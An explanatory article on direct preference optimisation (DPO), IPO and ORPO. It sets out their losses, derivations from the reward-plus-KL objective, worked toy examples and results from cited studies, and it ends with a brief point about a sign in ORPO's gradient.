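# Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and ORPO: what they optimise and how they change a model's weights

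## Preference data, reward models and the reference model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) are methods for training a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Both methods train the model to make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented DPO as a simpler replacement for an established procedure that needed a separate scoring model and reinforcement learning. ORPO followed in 2024.

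DPO and ORPO are post-training methods, used after a model's initial training on a huge quantity of text. Open models such as Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, went through a DPO stage. Lambert (2025), in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, judges that reinforcement learning still does better overall but needs far more infrastructure. DPO's derivation starts from the objective of reinforcement learning, the older method, so that method is explained first.

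### The probability of a response

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, all earlier tokens)

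Here x is the prompt, y is a response of T tokens, and π is the model (from "policy", the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that picks actions). If a model gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.18.

These products shrink very fast. A response of 300 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Programs therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum (Xiao and Zhu, 2026, *Foundations of Large Language Models*). The same response has a log-probability of about −208 (logarithms here are natural), which is easy to store. Logarithms also turn ratios into differences, which is convenient because preference training constantly compares probabilities.

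A toy case makes the later arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose a prompt allows only three responses, each one token long. A is the chosen response, B is the rejected one, and C is neither. Before preference training the model gives them these probabilities:

| Response | Role | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | chosen | 0.3 |
| B | rejected | 0.3 |
| C | neither | 0.4 |

For a real model, C would be every other response it could write. The three probabilities must add up to 1, so if A's probability rises, the combined probability of B and C must fall by the same amount.

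### Supervised fine-tuning

A freshly pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer it. Lambert's example is the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which such a model may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by training the model on example prompts with good responses. The quantity to minimise, called the loss, is the negative log-probability of the example response:

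SFT loss = −log π(y | x)

If A is the example response in the toy case, the loss is −log 0.3, or about 1.20, and it would fall to zero if A's probability reached 1. Pretraining uses the same loss, but SFT normally leaves the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to produce answers and not to predict users' questions.

### Weights, gradients and the optimiser

A model's weights are the numbers that determine its output. Large models have billions of them. Xiao and Zhu list versions of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model, with up to 405 billion. The model passes its input through layers of multiplications and additions that use these weights, producing a score for each possible next token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials. The toy model can have just three weights, each serving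 as the score for one response. Setting them to −1.20, −1.20 and −0.92 reproduces the starting probabilities.

The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. For SFT on response A, the gradient with respect to the three scores is (−0.7, 0.3, 0.4), so raising A's score lowers the loss and raising either of the others increases it. Training repeatedly computes the gradient, usually averaged over a small batch of examples, and moves each weight in the direction opposite to its entry's sign.

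The learning rate sets the size of the step. In the simplest scheme, each weight changes by the learning rate times its gradient entry. With a learning rate of 0.1, the toy scores move by +0.07, −0.03 and −0.04, and the probabilities become roughly 0.323, 0.292 and 0.385. This one step of SFT on A also lowers B's probability, even though nothing in the training data indicates that B was bad. Fine-tuning uses much smaller rates than pretraining. Lambert gives the example of OLMo 2, another Allen Institute model, which had a peak rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT. Xiao and Zhu recommend small rates in SFT partly because heavy updating can make a model forget what it learned earlier.

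Most training runs use a less simple scheme called Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients g and another, v, of their squares:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

weight ← weight − α × m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The learning rate is α, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero. The default decay rates are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, which are unrelated to DPO's β. Because Adam divides by the typical size of the gradient, multiplying every gradient by a hundred leaves the step almost unchanged. Kingma and Ba show that a step is usually bounded by roughly α. For a weight whose gradient has been zero at every earlier step, the bound is about 3.2α under the default settings. If a weight's gradient keeps changing sign, m stays small compared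 with √v and the weight barely moves.

On the toy model's first step, with α = 0.1, Adam would move the scores by +0.1, −0.1 and −0.1, although the gradient entries differ in size. The learning rate therefore limits how far a weight can move in a given number of steps, and that distance matters when the change is stored in a coarse number format such as bfloat16. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) attributes Adam's wide adoption to default settings that work across many problems. A common variant, AdamW, also shrinks each weight slightly towards zero at every step, and *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) suggests it for better results on unseen data.

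### Preference pairs and who labels them

SFT needs a person or another model to write a good answer. Recognising the better of two answers is often easier, and preference data relies on this. A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l (the subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing"). The label records only which response the judge preferred, so both may be correct or both wrong.

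The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from the pretrained GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). About 40 contractors, chosen through a screening test, ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. They agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so any method that learns from such data is fitting labels on which careful people often differ.

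AI models now do much of the labelling. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a judgement by a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but introduce systematic biases throughout the dataset. Some prompts, such as mathematics problems, don't need a human or AI judge because a program can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one.

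The responses can come from the model in training or from very different models. Lambert advises using the model itself or a closely related one, because models phrase things differently and a model learns more from comparisons of text it would plausibly produce.

### From comparisons to a reward model

The older route has three steps: SFT, reward model training and reinforcement learning. A reward model is a network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, r(x, y), meant to be higher for responses people prefer. Developers usually make it from a copy of the SFT model by replacing the final layer, which scores tokens, with one that outputs a single value.

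The labels contain no such numbers, only winners and losers. The bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical formula for paired contests. It gives each competitor a positive strength and sets the chance of winning equal to one's own strength divided by the sum of both. If the strengths are exponentials of the rewards, e^r, the formula becomes

P(chosen beats rejected) = e^(r_w) / (e^(r_w) + e^(r_l)) = σ(r_w − r_l)

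where r_w and r_l are the rewards of the two responses. The symbol σ denotes the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. It equals 0.5 at zero, approaches 1 for large positive inputs and approaches 0 for large negative ones. With rewards of 2 for the chosen response and 1 for the rejected one, the predicted chance that a judge prefers the chosen response is σ(1), or about 0.73.

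The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same 0.73, so preference data can never determine the absolute level of a reward. The formula also assumes that all responses can be ranked on a single scale. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards can reproduce those preferences, and Lambert notes that measured preferences sometimes don't fit a single order.

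Fitting the reward model means minimising −log σ(r_w − r_l) averaged over the dataset. In the example above the loss is 0.31. If the model had scored the two responses the other way round, the loss would be 1.31, and the gradient would raise r_w relative to r_l. Ouyang and colleagues tested this method by training reward models on data from four-fifths of their labellers and predicting the choices of the remaining fifth. The models were right 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the labellers they had trained on. Both figures are close to the rate at which the labellers agreed with each other, so a better model probably could not have predicted their choices much more accurately.

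### Reinforcement learning and the reference model

In the last step the language model writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Maximising the score alone gives poor results because the reward model is only an approximation and is least reliable on text unlike its training data. Lambert describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a language model against one of the two reward models. After about 150,000 training samples, further increases in that reward model's scores no longer came with increases in the other's.

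The usual remedy is to penalise the model for drifting from where it started. Developers keep a frozen copy of the SFT model, the reference model, and measure the drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = Σ π_θ(y | x) × log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The sum runs over all possible responses. The model in training is π_θ, with weights θ, and the reference model is π_ref. KL divergence is the average log-ratio between the two models' probabilities, over responses generated by the model in training. It is zero when both models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise.

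Suppose training moves the toy model from (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). The divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.3) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.3) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.4), or about 0.146. Swapping the two models gives 0.176, so KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense. In the direction used here, it grows large when the trained model assigns high probability to responses that were very unlikely under the reference model. A real model has too many possible responses to sum over, so programs estimate the divergence from sampled responses.

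The full objective, in the form Rafailov and colleagues give, is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The setting β controls how heavily the objective penalises drift from the starting model. If the reward model scores A at 1, B at 0 and C at 0.5, the starting model averages 0.5, with no penalty. The shifted model averages 0.7 before the penalty. After the penalty, it scores 0.685 if β is 0.1 but only 0.41 if β is 2, which is worse than the starting model. Putting all the probability on A would score 1 before the penalty, with a divergence of 1.20. At β = 0.1 that leaves 0.88, better than the moderate shift. A weak penalty therefore allows a model that gives the same answer every time. Rafailov and colleagues list preserving variety among the penalty's purposes, along with keeping the model where the reward model is accurate.

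Ordinary gradient descent cannot optimise this objective directly, because the reward depends on sampled text and the gradient cannot pass back through the discrete choice of each token. Reinforcement learning instead samples responses, scores them and raises the probability of those that did better than expected. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that restricts how far the model can change in one update. Labellers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT to that of the 175-billion-weight GPT-3.

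Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that PPO needs an additional "critic" network to estimate how much reward to expect. A developer may therefore have to run four networks at once: the model in training, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. DPO needs only the model in training and the reference model, and ORPO doesn't need the reference model either.

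## What DPO optimises

DPO aims to maximise the objective described above, average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. It doesn't need reinforcement learning because an exact formula gives the best model under this objective for any reward function. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged that formula to express the reward in terms of the model, which let them turn a loss for training reward models into a loss for training language models.

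### From the objective to the loss

Take one prompt x and some reward r(x, y) for every response. With the KL divergence written out, the task is to find the model π that maximises

Σ π(y | x) × [r(x, y) − β log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation with the same solution:

Σ π(y | x) × [log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y)/β]

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the other logarithm:

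Σ π(y | x) × log [π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β))]

This would be a KL divergence if the values in the denominator added up to 1 over all responses. They don't, so the next step divides them by their sum, Z(x):

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now

KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x)

Z(x) depends on the reward and the reference model but not on π, so the best π is the one that minimises the KL divergence. The divergence is lowest, at zero, when π equals π*, which is the reference model with each probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

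In the toy case, let A have a reward of 0.1 and the others zero, with β = 0.1. A's probability is multiplied by e, about 2.718, and the other two stay as they are. The products add up to Z = 1.515, and dividing by that gives the optimum:

| Response | Reference | After multiplying | Optimum π* | β log (π*/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.815 | 0.538 | 0.058 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.198 | −0.042 |
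| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.264 | −0.042 |

Researchers knew this solution before DPO, but Z(x) made it hard to use. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵⁰⁰ different responses of 300 tokens, and Z(x) is a sum over all of them. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels:

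P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(β log [π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

The last step puts the model in training, π_θ, in the place of the unknown π* and looks for the weights that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. That gives the loss for one pair, which training averages over the dataset:

DPO loss = −log σ(β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

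The DPO loss is the reward-model loss from the previous section with β log (π_θ/π_ref) in place of the reward. Computing it takes four log-probabilities per preference pair, two from the model being trained and two from the reference model.

### The implicit reward

The implicit reward is β log (π_θ/π_ref), shown for the toy optimum in the last column of the table. A and B have implicit rewards of 0.058 and −0.042, so they differ by 0.1, as they do in the original rewards. All three implicit rewards are lower than the originals by β log Z, which is 0.042 here. Because this shift is the same for every reward, it changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best model.

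Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function corresponds to exactly one implicit reward, apart from a shift that depends only on the prompt, provided the reference model gives every response a probability above zero. DPO therefore still fits a reward model, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, but the language model and its reference copy together serve as that reward model.

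At the start of training the two models are identical, every implicit reward is zero, and the loss on every pair is −log σ(0), or 0.693. Suppose training moves the toy model from (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) to (0.45, 0.15, 0.40). A's probability has grown by half and B's has halved, so the implicit rewards differ by 0.1 × log 3, or 0.110, and the loss falls to about 0.640. The loss is only 8% lower even though A is now three times as probable as B, because β multiplies the change in the log-ratio by 0.1.

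The optimum in the table has a slightly higher loss on this pair, 0.644, because a reward difference of 0.1 corresponds to judges choosing A over B only 52.5% of the time. If the dataset held many labels for the pair in that proportion, the average loss would be lowest at a difference of exactly 0.1. With a single label, or with labels that all agree, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows.

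### The gradient and its weight

The gradient of the loss on one pair is

−β × σ(r̂_l − r̂_w) × [∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x)]

where r̂_w and r̂_l are the two implicit rewards and ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the model's weights. Training steps in the opposite direction, so the bracket pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down.

The factor σ(r̂_l − r̂_w) scales each pair's contribution to the gradient. It is the probability, under the current implicit rewards, that a judge would have picked the rejected response. The factor starts at 0.5 for every pair. It is 0.88 when the rejected response's implicit reward is higher by 2, and 0.12 when the chosen response's is higher by 2. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the implicit rewards still rank wrongly, while pairs already ranked correctly by a wide margin have little effect.

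For the toy model's three scores, the first gradient is (−0.05, 0.05, 0), so gradient descent raises A's score, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged, whereas SFT on A also lowered C's. A real network uses the same weights to produce all its responses, so changing the probabilities of two responses also changes those of others, and the chosen response can become less probable.

"Wrongly" here means relative to the reference model. Suppose the rejected response was 20 times as probable as the chosen one under the reference model, and training has cut that to 10 times. The implicit rewards now rank the pair correctly, so the pair's weight is below 0.5, even though the model is still 10 times as likely to write the rejected response.

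Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one without this weighting. On a summarisation task, the resulting model wrote long runs of the word "when". A log-probability has no lower limit, so without the weight, training keeps lowering the rejected response's log-probability even after its probability has become tiny.

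### What β controls

β starts out as the strength of the KL penalty. In the loss it becomes a conversion rate between log-ratios and units of reward, as *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes it. The Bradley–Terry formula fixes the unit, since a reward difference of 1 always means that judges choose the better response 73% of the time. To express that preference, the model has to change the log of the chosen-to-rejected probability ratio by 1/β:

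| β | Change in the chosen-to-rejected ratio for a 73% preference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 7.4 times |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 times |

A small β therefore lets the model end up much further from the reference model. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that multiplying the reward and β by the same factor leaves the optimum unchanged. In the toy case, a reward of 1 with β = 1 gives the same 0.538, 0.198 and 0.264. The value of β would mean nothing on its own if the rewards could be rescaled freely, but preference labels prevent this by setting the size of the reward differences.

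β also multiplies the gradient, so one might expect a small β to slow training down. Adam's rescaling of the gradient mostly cancels this effect. What remains is the point at which a pair stops pushing. At β = 0.1, the log-ratio has to change ten times as much as at β = 1 before the weight fades to the same level. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

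### When DPO and the reward-model route agree

The derivation shows that DPO and the older route lead to the same model under four premises:

- judges' preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula;
- the pairs cover all the responses the model could give;
- the model is able to represent π*;
- training actually reaches the lowest loss.

Real training breaks all of them to some degree, and what matters is which breaches make the two routes diverge.

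Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO and RLHF share an optimum even when preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula, because both fit that formula to the same labels. If the formula describes people's preferences badly, both methods have the same error. The proof requires that some finite set of rewards fits the labels best, which is not the case when one response is always preferred to another.

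### Near-certain preferences and IPO

If judges always prefer A to B, the Bradley–Terry formula can match their preferences only if the reward difference is infinite. The optimal model then gives B a probability of zero whatever the value of β, because an infinite reward difference outweighs any finite KL penalty. Azar and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty gets weaker as preferences become more certain.

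Unanimous labels are much more common in small datasets. If 80% of judges prefer A, three independent labels will all favour A about half the time. With one label per pair, the observed preference is always 100%. In the toy case at β = 0.1, reducing the loss on such a pair from 0.693 to 0.1 would require making A about six billion times as probable as B.

Training with a separate reward model has the same flaw in theory. Azar and colleagues argue that the flaw matters less in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite, so the KL penalty can still counterbalance them. DPO has no separate reward model and so lacks this protection, though stopping training early provides some of it.

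Their remedy starts from a more general objective, which maximises the average of some increasing function of the probability that a response beats a competitor, minus the KL penalty. Under Bradley–Terry, DPO and the reward-model route correspond to choosing the log-odds, log (p/(1 − p)), as that function. Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a win probability from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.41, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses the probability itself, which can't exceed 1, and its loss is

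IPO loss = (log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] − 1/(2β))²

The DPO loss always falls as the gap between the two log-ratios grows. The IPO loss is lowest when the gap is 1/(2β) and rises beyond that. At β = 0.1 this target is 5, so the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's should grow 148-fold and then stop. If there are only two responses, both start equally likely and judges always choose the same one, IPO's optimum gives the winner a probability of 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.993 at β = 0.1, while DPO's optimum gives it a probability of 1 in both cases.

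Azar and colleagues checked this on a model with three possible responses and one label for each pair, all consistent with a single ranking. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put all the probability on the top response at every β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the starting model when β was large. They didn't test language models. The argument about the optimum doesn't depend on such tests, but they are needed to find out how close real training gets to it.

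IPO keeps DPO's dependence on the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO adds a fixed margin to the reference model's log-ratio. If the reference model favours the rejected response by more than that margin, the rejected response remains more likely even when the IPO loss is zero. Another proposal changes the penalty instead of the reward, replacing the KL divergence with the χ² divergence, which grows with the probability ratio rather than its logarithm. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this makes the method provably robust to over-optimisation.

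### Responses that no pair contains

The DPO loss depends only on the responses in the pairs. In the toy case, with pairs of A and B alone, the models (0.45, 0.15, 0.40) and (0.09, 0.03, 0.88) have the same loss of 0.640, because A is three times as probable as B in both. The KL divergence from the starting model is 0.08 for the first and 0.52 for the second, so the objective DPO was derived from would penalise the second model much more heavily.

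Azar and colleagues give a similar example for IPO, in which infinitely many models share the lowest loss. Reinforcement learning avoids this ambiguity because the reward model assigns C some score, perhaps a poor one, and the KL penalty applies to everything the model writes, including C. In DPO, what happens to C depends on how the network generalises from its training pairs.

No real dataset contains more than a handful of the possible responses to a prompt, so this premise always fails. Rafailov and colleagues recommend drawing the pairs from the reference model, so that they at least consist of responses that model is likely to produce. They handle pairs from an unknown model by first running SFT on the chosen responses and using the result as the reference model.

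### Models that cannot represent the optimum

The formula for π* assumes that training can set the probability of each response to each prompt independently. A language model has far fewer weights than there are combinations of prompt and response, so changing one probability changes others. The implicit rewards that a given network can express are therefore a small subset of all reward functions. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that if the true reward lies outside this subset, DPO selects the reward in it that best reproduces the preferences, weighting each pair by how often it occurs in the data.

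One example has three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a model with a single weight θ. The model scores the responses θ, −θ and 0, so it can raise the first score only by lowering the second. Training starts at θ = 0, where the responses are equally likely and the average reward is 1. The second response has the highest reward, so θ should decrease.

If nearly all the pairs compare the first response with the third, judges usually prefer the first, and DPO raises θ to fit those preferences. At β = 2, θ ends near 0.5, which gives the three responses probabilities of about 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31. The second response, which is the best, becomes the least likely, and the average reward drops to 0.88. Reinforcement learning with the correct reward would have lowered θ, even in this one-weight model. DPO would also have lowered θ if most pairs had compared the first response with the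 second.

The failure occurs even with clean labels, a large dataset and a good optimiser, and even though the starting model gives every response a probability of one third. However, it requires a model with very little capacity. A network with billions of weights has much more freedom, and the proof does not show how large the error would be for such a network.

Gopalan and colleagues also propose a fix, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable correction to the implicit reward of each training response. A penalty restricts these corrections to directions the model can't express. They compared AuxDPO with DPO and IPO on Llama 3.1 8B, using MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 exam questions with ten options each. They trained on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset with AI labels, in one version of the test, and on pairs made from MMLU-Pro in the other.

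| Training data | Before training | DPO | IPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Pro pairs | 25.4% | 46.6% | 47.2% | 52.0% |

The gap is widest when the training data differ from the test data. This is consistent with the theory, but a better score from a changed loss doesn't prove that limited capacity caused DPO's lower score.

A reward model can also be too weak to represent the truth, and then the comparison may turn in DPO's favour. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work through the combinations, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation:

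| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Language model can represent π\*** | equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Language model cannot** | reward-model route at least as good | either can win |

They tested the pattern on GPT-2 Large, using an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward and a version of DPO that draws fresh pairs from the model during training. They weakened the language model by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. Reinforcement learning did better when only the language model was weak, and DPO did better when only the reward model was weak.

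Limited data creates a further difference, even if both models are large enough. A reward model scores a finished response, whereas a language model chooses token by token, so its probability for an early token must reflect the rewards of everything that could follow, which is more complicated to learn. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which the reward for the first token depends on only k out of d features. With n pairs, DPO's squared error shrinks in proportion to d/n, while a suitably designed reward model can reach k log d / n. For 1,000 features of which 10 matter, that is roughly 1,000/n against 69/n, ignoring constants. They built the task to show this gap, but in experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 real preference pairs, the separate reward model also performed better than DPO as the data became scarcer.

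### Stopping short of the optimum

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO matches the reward-model route only under an additional condition, that the optimum of that route gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. This can fail when the reference model strongly favours the rejected response. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected response, B, 1,000 times as probable as the chosen response, A, and A's reward is higher by 0.1. At β = 0.1 the optimum reduces that ratio by a factor of e, which leaves B 368 times as probable as A.

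This example doesn't refute the equivalence. The derivation above never assumes that A ends up more likely than B, and Yang and colleagues grant that reinforcement learning would also leave B more likely here. The example does show that the objective both methods share improves on the reference model in proportion to the reward, so a model trained from a poor enough reference stays poor.

The point about training speed holds up better. The weight on a pair shrinks as the model raises the odds of the chosen response relative to the reference model, and it can become very small before the chosen response has overtaken the rejected one. If the odds start at 1,000 to 1 against the chosen response, the weight when the two responses become equally likely is 0.33 for β = 0.1, but only 0.001 for β = 1. The shrinking weight is therefore a minor obstacle at low β but can almost stop progress at high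 β.

People don't ordinarily train DPO to its lowest loss, and with near-certain labels there is no lowest loss to reach. The learning rate and the number of passes through the data determine where the model stops, so the trained model depends on those settings as well as on the loss.

### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO in 2023 on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion weights. The most direct test of the theory was a task with a known reward, in which GPT-2 Large continued the openings of film reviews and an existing sentiment classifier scored how positive the continuations were. They generated four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, which made six pairs per opening, and used the classifier to label the more positive one in each pair. They then trained with DPO, PPO and other methods in 22 runs with different settings, and measured the average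 reward and the KL divergence every 100 steps.

DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence. It even beat a version of PPO trained on the classifier's own scores instead of a learned reward. Shi and colleagues cite this experiment as a case where DPO won because the learned reward model was weak, but a weak reward model can't explain the win over the version of PPO that didn't use one. Since both methods have the same objective, PPO must have failed to optimise it fully.

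The second task was to summarise Reddit posts with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, using human preferences from an earlier project. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones. The sampling temperature controls how randomly a model picks tokens. At a temperature of zero, PPO's best setting, DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's won 57%. PPO's results also worsened much more at high temperatures. When the same models summarised news articles, which neither had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

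The researchers compared GPT-4's judgements with people's. In a direct comparison, human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's win rate was 54% when the prompt asked for concise summaries and 47% when it didn't, so the prompt's wording changed which method won. The human raters agreed with each other only 65% of the time.

For dialogue, the researchers trained the Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights on 170,000 conversations from Anthropic with human preference labels. GPT-4 compared the model's replies with the chosen replies in the dataset. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the chosen replies, and it did about as well as generating 128 replies and keeping the one a reward model scored highest. The comparison with PPO was weak because the only PPO model available came from another source, and the researchers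 found no setting at which it beat Pythia without preference training. They therefore treated the best-of-128 method as a rough stand-in for PPO.

These results showed that DPO, with almost no tuning, could match or beat the PPO implementations of the time on modestly sized models. They did not settle how DPO compares with carefully tuned reinforcement learning, which later studies have found to be competitive or better on difficult tasks.

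## What ORPO optimises

ORPO trains a pretrained model on preference pairs in one stage, without the separate SFT stage or the reference model that DPO uses. Its loss is the SFT loss plus a penalty that depends on how probable the rejected response is compared with the chosen one. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) does not derive this loss from a reward and a KL penalty, so finding out what ORPO optimises means examining the loss directly.

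### The loss

ORPO uses an average probability per token. For a response of T tokens,

log P(y | x) = (1/T) × [log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(y_T | x, all earlier tokens)]

P is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A 300-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.5 has a P of 0.5, although its probability as a whole is 5 × 10⁻⁹¹. The odds are then

odds(y | x) = P(y | x) / (1 − P(y | x))

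A P of 0.5 gives odds of 1, and a P of 0.8 gives odds of 4. Odds normally mean how many times more likely an event is to happen than not. This meaning applies only loosely here, because P is an average and not the probability of any event.

The loss for one preference pair is

ORPO loss = −log P(y_w | x) + λ × [−log σ(log (odds(y_w | x) / odds(y_l | x)))]

The first term is the SFT loss on the chosen response, averaged over its tokens. The second term falls as the chosen response's odds grow relative to the rejected one's. The weight of the second term is λ, and Hong and colleagues used values between 0.1 and 0.25 for their main models. Some software calls this weight "beta", but it has a different role from DPO's β.

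In the toy case, P is simply the probability, since each response is one token long. With λ = 0.1, the loss changes as follows when the model moves from (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) to (0.45, 0.15, 0.40):

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SFT term | 1.204 | 0.799 |
| Odds of A | 0.429 | 0.818 |
| Odds of B | 0.429 | 0.176 |
| Odds ratio | 1 | 4.64 |
| Odds term, before weighting | 0.693 | 0.195 |
| Total loss | 1.273 | 0.818 |

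The total falls by 0.455, of which the SFT term accounts for 0.405. At this λ, ORPO is mostly supervised fine-tuning.

### Why one stage

Hong and colleagues began their case for a single stage with an observation about SFT. They trained OPT-350M, a small model from Meta, on only the chosen responses in Anthropic's dialogue data, and tracked the log-probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses. The two rose together, and some rejected responses ended up more probable than the chosen ones.

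Hong and colleagues argue that SFT makes the rejected response more likely because its loss has no term that penalises that response. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the toy model SFT on A lowers B's probability without any such term. In a real network, the same weights produce both responses, which answer the same prompt in a similar style. SFT probably takes most of the probability from text that doesn't look like a dialogue reply, so both responses become more likely.

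They concluded that a mild penalty during SFT should be enough to separate the chosen and rejected responses, without a later preference stage. In a second run on the same model and data, they used the ORPO loss with λ = 1. The log-probability of the rejected responses fell, while that of the chosen responses rose about as much as under plain SFT.

Dropping the reference model also saves computation, since ORPO needs two forward passes per pair and DPO needs four. The overall saving is less than half because both methods also need a backward pass through the trained model to compute the gradient. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found that another method without a reference model ran about 20% faster than a standard DPO implementation and used about 10% less memory. They add that DPO could match the memory use if the program ran the reference model's passes separately.

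### The gradient

The derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z), and here z is the log of the odds ratio. The remaining step is the gradient of each log-odds:

∇ log odds = ∇ log P − ∇ log(1 − P) = ∇ log P + [P/(1 − P)] ∇ log P = ∇ log P / (1 − P)

The gradient of the odds term is therefore

−δ × [∇ log P(y_w | x) / (1 − P(y_w | x)) − ∇ log P(y_l | x) / (1 − P(y_l | x))]

δ = 1 / (1 + odds(y_w | x)/odds(y_l | x))

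The formula in Hong and colleagues' paper lacks the leading minus sign that *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) includes.

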